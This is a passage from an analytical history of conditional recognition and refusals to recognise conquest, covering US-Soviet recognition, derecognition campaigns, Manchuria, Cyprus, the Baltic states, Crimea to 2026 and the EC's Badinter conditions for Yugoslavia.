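The United States refused to recognise the Bolshevik government for sixteen years, and may have passed up its best offer near the start. Bellotti (2024), in *Frenemy at the Gates*, recounts that the American envoy William Bullitt went to Moscow secretly in early 1919, while the Bolsheviks were fighting a civil war, and reported that they accepted Washington's initial terms for starting the process of recognition. President Woodrow Wilson did not take up the offer. Britain and France recognised the Soviet government in 1924, and most of the rest of Europe had done so by 1927. As more countries recognised the regime and American companies continued to trade with it, the American refusal deprived it of less each year.

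The American demands had changed little by July 1933, when *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of Eastern European Affairs (Kelley)* set them out for President Franklin Roosevelt. The United States wanted the Soviet government to stop directing and financing communist activity in the United States, settle the debts of earlier Russian governments, and compensate Americans for confiscated property. It also wanted agreement on how the two countries would trade and how Soviet courts would treat foreigners. The claims in Kelley's tables add up to about $636 million without interest, more than half of it for confiscated property and bank deposits.

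Kelley advised settling all this before recognition. He pointed out that Britain and France had recognised the Soviet government first, and that their long debt negotiations afterwards had achieved nothing. Secretary of State Cordell Hull agreed. In a letter that appears in the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to President Roosevelt*, he called recognition and loans "two powerful weapons" and warned against giving up either separately. The Soviet government hoped that American recognition would deter Japan from attacking its Pacific provinces, but Hull believed that it wanted credits even more.

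Roosevelt negotiated directly with Maxim Litvinov, the Soviet foreign minister, and on 16 November 1933 they exchanged a set of letters. In Roosevelt and Litvinov (1933), in *Communications between the President Franklin D. Roosevelt and Maxim Litvinov*, recognition and the Soviet promises carry the same date. The promises differed greatly in what they required:

- Litvinov promised Americans in the Soviet Union freedom of worship, mostly by quoting Soviet decrees that already existed.
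- He promised them the best legal protection that any foreigners enjoyed there, including prompt notice to their consul after an arrest.
- He transferred to the United States the sums that Americans owed to the Soviet government as successor to earlier Russian governments, and he gave up a claim then before an American court.
- He promised that his government would not permit any group on its territory that aimed to overthrow the American political or social order.

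A separate paper, *Memorandum by President Roosevelt and the Soviet Commissar for Foreign Affairs (Litvinov)*, recorded a "gentleman's agreement" that the Soviet Union would pay at least $75 million on the debts. Roosevelt thought Congress would accept no less than $150 million, and he and Litvinov left the exact sum for later talks. Even $150 million was less than a quarter of the claims in Kelley's tables.

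The Soviet government would receive an American loan and pay more than the ordinary rate of interest on it, with the excess counting towards the debt. If, for example, it borrowed $100 million and paid five percentage points extra, the excess would be $5 million a year, and even the minimum settlement would take fifteen years to pay. The United States would thus have to lend new money to recover part of what it was owed. The memorandum also left the type of loan unclear, since it could come from the American government "or its nationals".

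The debt talks failed over that loan in early 1935. The Soviet ambassador, Alexander Troyanovsky, told Hull that the two sides were not far apart on the amount of the debt or the interest, but that his government insisted on a $100 million loan. He added that other countries were offering much better terms. The Americans wanted to lend to their own manufacturers, who would then give credit to Soviet buyers. *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Wiley) to the Secretary of State* reports that Soviet officials resented this arrangement as a way for the American government to control their purchases. They also feared that paying the United States would revive claims in other countries.

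Hull retaliated by withdrawing the naval and air attachés, closing the consulate general and cutting the embassy's staff. Litvinov told Wiley calmly that it was a good thing to put the negotiations "on ice" for a while. Wiley suspected that Litvinov was more disappointed than he appeared, because the failure would make it harder to borrow elsewhere, but saw no sign that he would change his position.

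Kelley's prediction about the debts came true, but that does not prove his advice would have worked. Sixteen years without recognition had not produced a payment. After 1933 the United States still withheld the loan, which Hull had considered the more effective of his two weapons, but got no settlement.

The promise about subversion did not last either. Litvinov's letter covered organisations under Soviet control or receiving Soviet money but never named the Communist International, the Moscow-based body that coordinated communist parties abroad. In August 1934 the US State Department concluded that a meeting of the International's executive committee in Moscow had violated the pledge by discussing the policies of the American party. The International held a full congress in Moscow the next summer. *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State* (Bullitt, 1935) reports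 that when Bullitt delivered a protest, the Soviet official who received it told him before reading it that his government would reject it. The formal reply denied that the Soviet Union had accepted any obligation concerning the International, but Washington did not break off relations.

Recognition may still have been worth granting. Bellotti argues that the International had little success in the United States before 1933 and that diplomatic contact afterwards laid a foundation for the wartime alliance of 1941. Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union gave both governments a strong motive to cooperate anyway, so it is hard to say how much the embassies added. But neither the International's lack of success nor the diplomatic contact depended on the conditions Washington had demanded for sixteen years.

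### Did commercial demands do better?

Demands about money appear to have achieved more than political demands, with the Soviet debts as an exception. Mexico agreed to settle financial claims and protected American oil holdings for a time, while Romania kept its Jews from citizenship and the Soviet government went on hosting the Communist International. The United States received nothing on the Soviet debts, although that demand was purely about money and the two sides had narrowed it to a range of $75 million to $150 million.

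It seems to matter more whether the regime still had to do something difficult after recognition. Litvinov's letter itself transferred the claims, so his government had nothing left to refuse. The Mexican claims conventions were ready for signature as soon as relations resumed. But naturalising a minority, restraining foreign communists and repaying a debt all take years, so the commitment problem from the formal models applies to money as much as to rights. The Mexican oil assurance was also a long-term promise, and it too weakened over time.

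An advantage of commercial demands is that both sides can usually tell whether the regime has met them. There could be no doubt, for example, that the $75 million was unpaid. In 1880, by contrast, the powers could treat a new constitutional article as religious equality, although few Jews stood to benefit from it.

The regimes also needed recognition to different degrees. Obregón needed loans and soon needed help against a rebellion, and the other major lenders were waiting for the United States to act first. The Soviet government already had relations with most of Europe and could buy American goods without American recognition. Mexico might therefore have conceded more than the Soviet Union no matter what Hughes had asked for.

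Three cases cannot separate these explanations. They are well-known bargains that ended in recognition, so they leave out every regime that rejected the terms and stayed unrecognised, and cannot show how often conditions produce a promise. The only commercial demand with lasting results came from a powerful neighbour, so proximity may explain those results as well as the subject of the demand does. The cases are evidence against the idea that a demand succeeds merely because it is specific and financial. Governments have continued to demand changes in how new states rule. *Conditional recognition as an instrument of ethnic conflict regulation* (Caplan, 2002) calls the European Community's 1991 conditions for the Yugoslav republics a revival of the Berlin approach.

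### Taking recognition back

Most lawyers follow the Montevideo Convention in ruling out the withdrawal of recognition, even though threatening it might help to enforce promises if they weaken once recognition is granted. Others would allow withdrawal only when the target has lost its territory, its government or its independence. When Hull cut the American mission in 1935, he did not withdraw recognition. Britain, China and Mexico had earlier gone further and broken off relations with Moscow over its revolutionary activities, but lawyers do not treat that as withdrawing recognition either.

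Governments still withdraw recognition, though only from some targets. *The Diplomacy of State Derecognition* treats the 193 members of the United Nations as effectively immune, because everyone assumes that they are states. Contested entities outside the UN are vulnerable, above all Taiwan, Western Sahara and Kosovo. More than thirty states, including the United States, switched recognition from Taiwan to the People's Republic of China from the 1970s, and only twelve recognised Taiwan in 2025. More than eighty UN members have at some time recognised the Sahrawi republic, which, like Morocco, claims Western Sahara, but over half of them no longer do. Of the 119 states that had recognised Kosovo, fewer than twenty have withdrawn, frozen or suspended their recognition.

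Most of the governments that withdraw recognition are small, poor former colonies in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific. They usually act under pressure from the state that claims the territory, which is China, Morocco or Serbia (with Russian support). The Dominican Republic withdrew recognition from Taiwan in 2018 after obtaining a $3.1 billion package of infrastructure and investment from China. India's withdrawal of recognition from the Sahrawi republic coincided with an industrial trade agreement with Morocco. Some governments justify the decision in words that the claimant's diplomats drafted, often copying them exactly.

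Domestic politics also affects recognition. Saint Lucia recognised Taiwan in 1984, dropped it in 1997 and recognised it again in 2007, each time after a change of government. São Tomé and Príncipe withdrew its recognition of Kosovo in 2013 partly because of a rivalry between its president and its prime minister.

None of these withdrawals resembles enforcing a promise. Apart from the Sahrawi republic, which Morocco says controls no proper territory, the derecognised entities had the same attributes of statehood when they lost recognition as when they received it. They could not have prevented the loss by governing better or keeping their word. The states that withdrew recognition did have leverage, but they used it to get money or favours from China, Morocco and Russia, and from Taiwan, which has long paid for recognition with aid. Vanuatu and Tuvalu recognised two breakaway regions of Georgia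 at Russia's urging and withdrew recognition when Russian support ended.

States that campaign for derecognition want the territory to submit, but there is little sign that it does. *The Diplomacy of State Derecognition* claims that withdrawing recognition generally pushes targets towards concessions, but its own cases suggest the opposite. As Taiwan lost embassies, anti-China feeling there grew and its government moved closer to the United States. Serbia's campaign stalled its EU-sponsored talks with Kosovo, which retaliated with trade barriers. Morocco became more assertive in Western Sahara, and the Sahrawi leadership did not give up its claim. These disputes were already bitter, so derecognition may have resulted from the hostility as much as it caused it.

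Suspending recognition looks like a better way to enforce a condition, because a government can lift a suspension once the other side complies. Several states have suspended recognition of Kosovo or the Sahrawi republic, usually until negotiations make progress. Kenya and Malawi suspended recognition of the Sahrawi republic pending UN resolutions and later withdrew it completely. But the Sahrawi leaders could not have met that condition on their own, because progress in the UN talks also depended on Morocco.

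## Refusal to recognise conquest: Manchuria and later cases

The governments that bargained with Romania, Mexico and the Soviet Union were all willing to grant recognition if their conditions were met. A government that refuses to recognise a conquest offers no terms for recognising it. It wants the conqueror to leave or, failing that, other states to go on treating conquest as unlawful. Governments rarely pursued either aim before the First World War. When Germany took most of Alsace-Lorraine and five billion francs from France in 1871, the other powers accepted this as a normal result of war, as O'Mahoney recounts in *Denying the Spoils of War* (2018). Governments first refused collectively to recognise a conquest after Japan seized Manchuria.

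### Manchuria, 1931–33

On 18 September 1931 an explosion damaged a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, in north-eastern China. The Kwantung Army, the Japanese force stationed there under treaty rights, used the explosion as a pretext to carry out its existing plan to seize the city's arsenal and several nearby towns. The army acted largely independently of the civilian government in Tokyo. China appealed to the League of Nations, and to the United States under the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, whose signatories had renounced war as a way of settling disputes.

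The League's Council at first merely noted Japan's assurance that it had no territorial designs on Manchuria. In October, after Japanese aircraft bombed the city of Chinchow, the Council asked Japan to withdraw its troops to the railway zone. The army advanced instead. In December the Council appointed a commission under Britain's Lord Lytton to establish the facts. The army occupied Chinchow on 3 January 1932.

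Stimson responded on 7 January with a note to China and Japan. He wrote that the United States "does not intend to recognise any situation, treaty or agreement" brought about by means that violated the Kellogg-Briand Pact. He asked Britain to send a similar note, but the Foreign Secretary, Sir John Simon, refused, and no other state sent one.

At the end of January Japanese forces attacked Shanghai, where many Westerners lived, and foreign opinion turned against Japan. On 9 March Pu Yi, the former emperor of China, took office as head of Manchukuo, a new state in Manchuria that the Japanese army controlled. Two days later the League Assembly declared, with Japan abstaining, that members must not recognise any situation or treaty brought about by breaking the League's Covenant or the Kellogg-Briand Pact.

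Japan left Shanghai in May under an agreement brokered by Western powers, but it stayed in Manchuria and recognised Manchukuo on 15 September. When the Lytton commission reported in October, it criticised both sides and avoided formally naming Japan as the aggressor, but it advised against recognising the new state. Several of the larger powers were inclined to accept Manchukuo anyway. Smaller ones such as Czechoslovakia and Ireland pressed for a firm refusal, and a new Japanese offensive in January 1933 strengthened their case. The Assembly adopted the commission's main findings on 24 February, and on 27 March Japan announced that it was leaving the League.

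Most League members held to the refusal, but El Salvador recognised Manchukuo in 1934, Italy and Franco's Spain in 1937, Germany in 1938 and Hungary in 1939. Other allies and clients of Germany and Japan followed during the Second World War. In April 1941 the Soviet Union, which wanted to avoid conflict on its eastern border, promised Japan that it would respect Manchukuo's territory, but Soviet troops overran Manchukuo in August 1945.

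### What Stimson and Hoover expected

President Herbert Hoover was the first to suggest withholding recognition. In November 1931 he ruled out an embargo on Japan because he thought it would lead to war. He considered recalling the American ambassador while publicly promising that the United States would not fight. Stimson objected that such a promise would leave Japan with no fear of a blockade. Two days later Hoover proposed announcing that Washington would not recognise a treaty that China signed under military pressure. In December, three of four State Department experts recommended economic sanctions, but Hoover feared the reaction at home during the Depression.

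In 1915 the United States had sent a similar note about concessions that Japan was demanding from China. Stanley Hornbeck, who ran the State Department's Far Eastern division, thought the note had achieved nothing. Stimson believed it had helped China win back its rights in Shantung province, though this took until 1922.

Stimson and Hoover agreed on the 1932 note but wanted it for different reasons. Stimson hoped Japan would read it as a warning that stronger measures might follow. Hoover saw it as a substitute for stronger measures, and in February Stimson talked him out of announcing that the United States would never go beyond moral pressure. By then the attack on Shanghai had shown that the warning had failed. Stimson began to justify the policy differently, writing in his diary that he wanted to "put the situation morally in its right place". In a public letter to Senator William Borah,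 he argued that if other governments also refused recognition, Japan could gain no legal title to what it had taken and China would eventually recover its rights.

Japan had little reason to give way. The doctrine proved "incredibly ineffectual", in the words of the U.S. State Department's *The Mukden Incident of 1931 and the Stimson Doctrine*, because Japan already controlled Manchuria and Americans had little desire for sanctions, let alone war. Britain did not want to antagonise Japan. The officers conquering Manchuria were also not the officials who had to answer for it abroad. Above all, Japan could govern Manchukuo and exploit its resources without anyone's recognition, but would have had to give up the whole territory to satisfy the League.

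A. Lawrence Lowell, the president of Harvard, thought the refusal might be dangerous. He imagined China ceding control of southern Manchuria while American merchants, with their government's support, ignored the Japanese customs officers there, and asked how long peace would last. If the United States would not fight for a fair settlement, he argued, it should eventually recognise whatever situation developed. Stimson replied in August 1932 that war was now illegal and so could no longer create rights, and that moral disapproval carried new weight when the whole world expressed it. The two men disagreed about whether leaving ownership unsettled for years would threaten peace more than accepting a conquest. By this time neither was relying on the refusal to get Japan out of Manchuria.

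### Rule maintenance

O'Mahoney concludes that governments keep using non-recognition, though it does the conqueror little harm, because they direct it mainly at one another. If a state conquers its neighbour and nobody drives it out, other governments may all still object to conquest, but none can be sure that the rest do. By refusing recognition publicly and together, they make their objection common knowledge, which means that everyone knows about it, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. O'Mahoney calls this rule maintenance.

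Common knowledge is useful because governments seldom want to punish an aggressor alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sanctions work only if eight of ten governments take part, and that each will take part if it expects seven others to do so. All ten may want to punish the next conquest and still do nothing, because each suspects that the others have stopped caring. Private messages do not fully solve the problem, because the sender cannot be certain that a message arrived, and a recipient who confirms it cannot be certain that the confirmation arrived. In a public vote, each government sees the others vote and knows that they see it too.

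The rule also affects how states justify taking territory. As long as everyone knows that conquest is unlawful, a state that does so has to present it as something else, such as liberation or self-defence, and others can judge that excuse.

But a refusal that requires so little of governments doesn't show which of them would make sacrifices to enforce the rule. Those that would will sign a declaration, and so will those that value the rule but would never make sacrifices for it. A would-be conqueror therefore learns that the signatories disapprove, but not whether they will act. It can identify only the governments that care too little about the rule even to sign.

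### Twenty-one disputed conquests

O'Mahoney checked this theory against twenty-one disputes since the First World War. In each, at least one state used force across a border, the winner claimed a political gain that others kept contesting, and no international organisation had authorised the force. These criteria exclude most civil wars, as well as gains that soon disappeared, such as Somalia's advance into Ethiopia in 1977. They also exclude settlements that both sides accepted, such as the Dayton agreement that ended the Bosnian war. He leaves out the conquests of the Second World War because he thinks hardly any international order was left to maintain.

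He uses "collective non-recognition" to mean that other states broadly reject the gain, usually through the League or the UN. The rejection does not have to be unanimous or legally binding. For example, he accepts a Security Council resolution that failed only because of a veto as evidence that states rejected a conquest. He makes an overall judgement about each case, since states can disagree or change their minds, which makes some cases hard to classify. By his count, states collectively refused recognition in ten cases and did not in another ten. Kashmir is mixed, since most governments have never taken a formal position on who owns it.

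O'Mahoney attributes eight of the ten cases without non-recognition to governments' inability to agree that a conquest had taken place. Sometimes they had another principle to weigh against the ban on force. When India seized Goa from Portugal in 1961, the Soviet Union and many newly independent states welcomed the end of a colony, while the United States and Britain deplored the use of force. In the same year Dahomey, now Benin, took a Portuguese fort of about one square kilometre and met no significant protest. Bangladesh is another such case, because its supporters appealed to self-determination.

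In three cases it was unclear whether one state had attacked another. In 1948 India annexed Hyderabad, a princely state that had declined to join either India or Pakistan. In 1962 Ethiopia absorbed Eritrea, which was already federated with it. When North Vietnam conquered the South in 1975, many governments regarded the war as a contest between two claimants to a single country.

The other two cases involved islands that both sides had long claimed. Iran took the Tunb islands in 1971 and stationed troops on nearby Abu Musa under an agreement with the emirate of Sharjah. China seized some of the Paracels from South Vietnam in 1974. South Vietnam then withdrew its request for an urgent Security Council meeting because it expected a Chinese veto. The ruler of Hyderabad had also withdrawn his complaint to the UN. Both may have acted under duress, but other governments treated the withdrawals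 as voluntary.

Kuwait is different because force undid the conquest. Iraq invaded in August 1990, and within a week the Security Council declared the annexation void and told states not to recognise it. An American-led coalition had expelled the Iraqi army by the end of the following February. The early refusal to recognise the annexation may have helped to assemble that coalition.

Most governments abandoned the rule against recognising conquest in the case of Ethiopia. The League imposed economic sanctions when Italy invaded in 1935, and most members withheld recognition for a while after Italy won, but by the end of 1938 a clear majority had recognised the conquest. Britain and others wanted Italy's help against Germany, and they were abandoning collective resistance to aggression in general. Italy still entered the war on Germany's side in June 1940, and a few weeks later Britain announced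 that it no longer recognised the Italian king as emperor of Ethiopia. The United States was among the few countries that had refused recognition throughout.

These explanations rely so heavily on ambiguity that it is hard to see what would count against the theory. O'Mahoney treats an act as a violation only if other states treat it as one. A government that has decided to accept a conquest is likely to avoid calling it aggression, so the ambiguity may be a result of the decision rather than its cause. Manchuria is also a difficult case for the theory, because the League refused recognition even though the Lytton commissioners denied that this was a simple case of one country invading another. O'Mahoney acknowledges this and suggests that states may act to protect a rule that is merely under threat. If so, ambiguity does not reliably stop them from acting, and something else must explain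 why they accepted the conquest of Goa but not that of Manchuria.

### Northern Cyprus and Bangladesh

In both Cyprus and East Pakistan, a neighbouring country's army invaded and a new state arose in the territory it occupied. Other governments recognised Bangladesh within months, but Turkey is still the only state to recognise the Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus.

Turkey landed troops in Cyprus in July 1974, after a coup backed by Greece's military rulers overthrew the island's president. The United States, Britain and the UN did not treat the landing as aggression, since the Turkish Cypriots had real grievances. In August, however, Turkey abandoned peace talks in Geneva and attacked again to improve its bargaining position, and most governments stopped excusing its actions. When Turkish Cypriot leaders declared independence in 1983, British and UN officials argued that recognition would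 legitimise the use of force. The United States also refused recognition, although Henry Kissinger, its Secretary of State during the invasion, had cared more about good relations with Turkey than about international law.

India invaded East Pakistan in December 1971, after months in which Pakistan's army had killed huge numbers of civilians there. China, Pakistan's ally, kept Bangladesh out of the UN until 1974. Its ambassador called the new state a product of aggression and complained that India still had troops there and was holding more than 90,000 prisoners. Few governments agreed. Bangladesh's leaders had won an election before the invasion, and India quickly promised to withdraw its army and did so. O'Mahoney finds that British officials relied heavily on this promise, although Britain also had tea and jute interests to protect. He thinks they would have found recognition much harder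 to defend if India had stayed.

A promise to withdraw is a reasonable test of whether an invader wants territory, but it was easier for India to make than for Turkey. India had already achieved its aim of splitting its main rival in two, and could leave without losing anything important. A Turkish withdrawal would have left the Turkish Cypriots without the army on which their separate rule depended. Pakistan itself recognised Bangladesh in February 1974, while the government of Cyprus has never accepted its loss and has lobbied other states to keep withholding recognition.

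Isolation may have had some effect on the Turkish Cypriots. In 2004 about 65% of them voted for a UN plan that would have reunified the island and also brought them into the European Union. About 76% of Greek Cypriots voted against it. Their government was already recognised and was about to join the EU whatever the result. Other states' refusal to recognise the north had made the Greek Cypriot side more comfortable with the stalemate.

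### Saving face and deterring conquest

The League's public debates cannot show whether its members were maintaining a rule or saving face, because governments that only want to look active also make speeches about principle. Private records are better evidence. O'Mahoney reasons that politicians who use a refusal to satisfy voters will privately discuss pressure groups and elections, and will be glad that it commits them to nothing. Those who want to maintain a rule will privately discuss precedents, and may admit that the refusal will not change the conqueror's behaviour.

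The Manchurian records contain evidence of both face-saving and rule maintenance. American leaders do not seem to have been giving in to public pressure. Stimson met the chief editorial writer of the *New York Times* to argue against anything stronger than diplomatic sanctions. But Hoover valued the policy because it took the place of action. Hornbeck noted privately that it would answer the charge that the League and its members were impotent, and Simon wanted to keep in step with the League without offending Japan more than necessary. O'Mahoney argues that such motives faded during the crisis until only rule maintenance remained persuasive. The evidence shows that the rule was the one justification everybody could accept. It is weaker evidence that the rule was why each government signed, because a government can save face and maintain a rule with the same vote.

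There is little sign that these refusals deter conquest. Italy attacked Ethiopia less than three years after the League had rejected Manchukuo. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 even though most states had refused to recognise South Ossetia, which Russia split from Georgia in the war of 2008. The publisher's summary of O'Mahoney's book goes too far in describing non-recognition as "proven ineffective as a coercive tool or deterrent", because the twenty-one cases include only attempted conquests. A ruler who decided against an invasion because nobody would recognise the result would not appear among them. Nuclear weapons and alliances have also discouraged conquest since 1945, so even a decline in conquest would not show that refusals caused it.

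The ten collective refusals do allow a check on whether the conquests lasted:

| Conquest | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Manchuria, 1931–32 | Soviet troops overran it in 1945 |
| Aksai Chin, 1962 | China still holds it |
| Namibia, 1966–89 | South Africa withdrew under a regional peace settlement; Namibia became independent in 1990 |
| Arab territories, 1967 | Israel returned Sinai to Egypt under a peace treaty but kept the Golan Heights and the West Bank |
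| Northern Cyprus, 1974 | Turkish troops remain |
| East Timor, 1975 | Indonesia left after a referendum in 1999 |
| Western Sahara, 1975 | Morocco holds most of it |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 1991–94 | Azerbaijan retook it by force in 2020 and 2023 |
| South Ossetia, 2008 | Russian troops remain |
| Crimea, 2014 | Russia still holds it |

Four of the ten conquests have ended, and Israel has given up part of a fifth. Military force ended two of the four. In the other two, Namibia and East Timor, the occupier agreed to leave after its own situation had changed. South Africa was fighting an expensive war in Angola, and Indonesia had just been through a financial crisis and the fall of President Suharto. Because the UN had never accepted either occupation, it could organise the vote that followed. Refusal therefore kept a way to end the occupations open, but it took other pressures to make the occupiers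 leave.

The case of Nagorno-Karabakh partly supports Lowell's fear. No UN member recognised the Armenian-backed republic there, not even Armenia, so the territory legally remained Azerbaijan's. When Azerbaijan became strong enough to retake it, the Armenian side could not appeal to an accepted border.

Refusals also weaken when a powerful state wants something else more. The United States recognised Israeli sovereignty over the Golan Heights in 2019. In 2020 it recognised Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara as part of a deal in which Morocco established relations with Israel.

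### The Baltic states, 1940–91

O'Mahoney's list omits one of the longest refusals because he excludes the conquests of the Second World War. The Soviet Union occupied Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in June 1940 and annexed them in August. On 23 July Sumner Welles, the acting American Secretary of State, condemned the takeover, and the United States never recognised it. The US government had already frozen the three countries' assets in American banks, and it allowed their diplomats to keep working, funded largely from those assets. It kept to this policy even while it was allied with the Soviet Union against Germany.

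Other governments were less consistent. Sweden recognised the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states. Australia recognised it in 1974 and reversed the decision the next year, after a change of government. Britain accepted that the Soviet Union controlled the three countries but not that it did so lawfully. Even so, in the late 1960s Britain sold the gold that their central banks had deposited in London and used the money to settle British claims against Moscow. It returned an equivalent amount after 1991.

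The refusal to recognise the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states preserved their legal identity. In 1991 many governments resumed relations with them instead of recognising them as new countries, and the three could claim their pre-1940 property and treaties. Estonia and Latvia also relied on this continuity when they gave automatic citizenship only to people who had been citizens in 1940 and to their descendants. Hundreds of thousands of Soviet-era settlers had to apply for it.

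Refusing to recognise the Soviet annexation did not bring about the Baltic states' independence. The Soviet Union governed the three countries for nearly half a century, deported many of their people and suffered no serious penalty for it. They became free after Mikhail Gorbachev had loosened Soviet control, mass movements had demanded independence and a coup in Moscow had failed in August 1991. The other twelve Soviet republics also became independent by the end of that year, although other states had not contested their place in the Soviet Union in this way. Moscow recognised the Baltic states a few months before the rest, and their legal case may have helped, but the Soviet collapse would probably have freed them anyway.

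### Crimea, 2014–26

Pro-Russian armed men seized Crimea's parliament in February 2014, and Russia annexed the peninsula in March after a referendum that Western governments called illegal. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members backed a resolution against recognising any change in Crimea's status, but Russia vetoed it. The General Assembly then passed a similar resolution by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions. Only a few governments, including those of Syria, Cuba and Nicaragua, accepted the annexation. Several ambassadors said their votes were meant to reaffirm the UN's principles. O'Mahoney takes this as support for his theory, though he concedes that the private records are still closed.

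In 2022 Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine and claimed to annex four more regions. This time 143 states voted in the General Assembly to reject the annexations, and Western governments imposed much heavier sanctions than in 2014. This is consistent with the theory that a rule is easier to enforce after states have publicly reaffirmed it. But the second invasion was also far larger and bloodier, which would explain the stronger response even if the 2014 votes had no effect.

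The United States offered to break with the refusal in April 2025. President Donald Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff circulated terms that included American legal recognition of Russian control of Crimea, as the pseudonymous and strongly pro-Ukrainian blogger Beefeater Fella recounts in *A Concise History of Twenty Peace Offers by Ukraine* (2026). In June 2025 Russia demanded international recognition of its control of Crimea and the other four regions. An American draft that leaked that November would have treated Crimea, Luhansk and Donetsk as Russian de facto, which was weaker than the legal recognition offered in April but covered more land.

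An outline American plan from October 2026 relied on other inducements. According to Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026), Ukraine would give up its bid to join NATO in return for investment and EU membership, and Russia would get eased sanctions and partly restored ties with the West. Donbas (the Donetsk and Luhansk regions) would contain a demilitarised zone.

In November American negotiators suggested redrawing the boundaries of Donetsk and Luhansk, the Ukrainian news site NV (2026) reported, citing *The Economist*. President Vladimir Putin could then claim on paper to control both regions, while Ukraine would keep the cities it still held. Ukraine rejected the idea. Meduza's *Ukraine rejects U.S. proposal to redraw Donetsk and Luhansk borders* (2026) cites a Ukrainian source close to the talks, who told *The Telegraph* that Ukraine would never recognise Russia's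 hold on occupied land, either de facto or de jure.

On 12 November, Putin told the American envoys that he would accept only Russia's "state border" as the dividing line, according to *Putin's Ukraine peace plan* (Averre, 2026). Russia draws that border around all of the four regions, including land that its army has failed to capture. Russia has demanded recognition, so it does value it, but not enough to give up its other claims in exchange.

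By early December 2026 the United States had offered to recognise Russian control of Crimea but had not done so. Other states would still have a legal duty to refuse recognition if it did, even if Ukraine agreed to cede the peninsula. Business deals could also weaken the refusal without formally recognising Russian control, and in 2014 the General Assembly asked states to avoid any dealings that might imply recognition. US envoy Steve Witkoff and Putin's envoy Kirill Dmitriev discussed turning Crimea into a luxury resort, according to a *Washington Post* report that 24 Канал's *Перетворити Крим на елітний курорт* (2026) summarises.

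European governments were meanwhile preparing their own framework for talks with Russia, which included a working group on territorial disputes and a "snapback" mechanism for sanctions, as Nowakowsky reports in *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism* (2026). The mechanism would let governments lift sanctions in return for a promise and restore them if Russia broke it, but they have no comparable way to recognise Crimea as Russian on a trial basis.

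## Yugoslavia: conditions judged by a legal commission

In December 1991 the twelve governments of the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, offered recognition to Yugoslav republics that met published conditions, and asked a panel of judges to check whether the applicants met them. Yugoslavia, a federation of six republics, was breaking up. Slovenia and Croatia had declared independence on 25 June. The federal army fought for a few days in Slovenia and then for months in Croatia, alongside local Serbs who did not want to live in a Croatian state.

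At Brioni in July, the Community persuaded both republics to suspend their declarations of independence for three months. The army then left Slovenia, which secured Slovenia's independence in practice. Woźnica (2025) points out in *Działalność Komisji Badintera w kontekście uznania państw powstałych po rozpadzie Socjalistycznej Federacyjnej* that the withdrawal also freed the army to concentrate on Croatia. Western governments still withheld recognition, largely because they feared encouraging the break-up of the Soviet Union. By mid-December, after Ukraine had voted for independence, this fear had mostly faded, and Germany was pressing for recognition of Croatia and Slovenia.

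### What the republics had to promise

The Community's foreign ministers adopted two declarations in Brussels on 16 December. Noterdaeme, Mérimée and Hannay (1991), in *Letter dated 17 December 1991 from the Representatives of Belgium, France*, sent both texts to the UN Security Council. The first set out guidelines for all new states in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, which had to have a democratic basis and to commit themselves in good faith to peaceful negotiation. The guidelines contained five requirements:

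- respect for the UN Charter and for two European agreements, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 and the Charter of Paris of 1990, above all their commitments on human rights, democratic government and the rule of law
- legal protection for minorities and for ethnic and national groups
- respect for all frontiers, which states could change only peacefully and by common agreement
- acceptance of existing commitments on disarmament, nuclear non-proliferation and regional security
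- a commitment to settle questions of state succession and regional disputes by agreement, using arbitration where appropriate

The ministers also ruled out recognising entities that resulted from aggression, and promised to consider how recognition would affect neighbouring states.

The second declaration applied only to Yugoslavia. Each republic had one week, until 23 December, to say whether it wanted recognition and accepted the guidelines. It also had to accept a draft convention under discussion at the Community's peace conference, especially the chapter on human rights and minorities, and to keep supporting the conference and the UN's peace efforts. Lord Carrington, the former British foreign secretary who chaired the conference, would pass the applications to an arbitration commission for advice. The Community would implement its decision on 15 January 1992.

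The last paragraph required a republic to guarantee that it had no territorial claims on a neighbouring Community state and would not conduct hostile propaganda against it, including by using a name that implied such claims. The paragraph named no republic but was aimed at Macedonia, which shares its name with a region of neighbouring Greece.

The most demanding condition was the draft convention's "special status" provisions, under which minorities would run much of their own local government, policing, courts and schooling. The other conditions mostly required declarations of intent, which a government could supply within a week.

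According to Caplan's *Europe and the Recognition of New States in Yugoslavia*, supporters of the policy hoped that the prospect of recognition might deter the Serbian leadership in Belgrade from continuing the war. They hoped that actual recognition would turn an internal conflict into one between states, which would give outsiders more grounds to intervene, and that it would make independence look like the permanent solution. They also hoped the conditions would get the new states to treat their minorities in ways that removed some causes of the fighting.

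### The Badinter Commission

The Community had set up the commission in August 1991, together with the peace conference. Its five members were presidents of constitutional courts, and Robert Badinter of France chaired it. Yugoslavia's federal presidency had the right to choose two of them but could not agree on any names, so the three members the Community had appointed chose the other two.

The ministers had expected the commission to arbitrate disputes between the republics, but it only gave advice. Alain Pellet, a consultant to the commission, describes its methods in *Note sur la Commission d'arbitrage de la Conférence européenne pour la paix* (1991). The judges corresponded with the republics largely by fax, refused requests for hearings and never sent anyone to Yugoslavia to investigate. For the recognition cases, they sent each applicant a questionnaire. On 10 January 1992 they asked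 the presidents of Croatia and Macedonia for more information. The answers came the next day, and the judges issued all four opinions on recognition that day.

Pellet doubts that a judicial body was suited to judging the applications. The commission had to rely on what the applicants sent it, and it could hardly reject statements about what they intended to do. It could establish that Croatia had passed a law on minorities but had no means of finding out how Croatian officials treated Serbs.

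The Community did not use the commission for the former Soviet republics, although the same guidelines applied to them. It recognised eight of them on 31 December, relying only on their assurances.

### Why it mattered that Yugoslavia was dissolving

In November 1991 Carrington asked the commission to settle a disagreement about what was happening to Yugoslavia. Serbia argued that some republics were seceding from a state that would continue without them. Others replied that the federation was disintegrating and that all six republics would be its equal successors.

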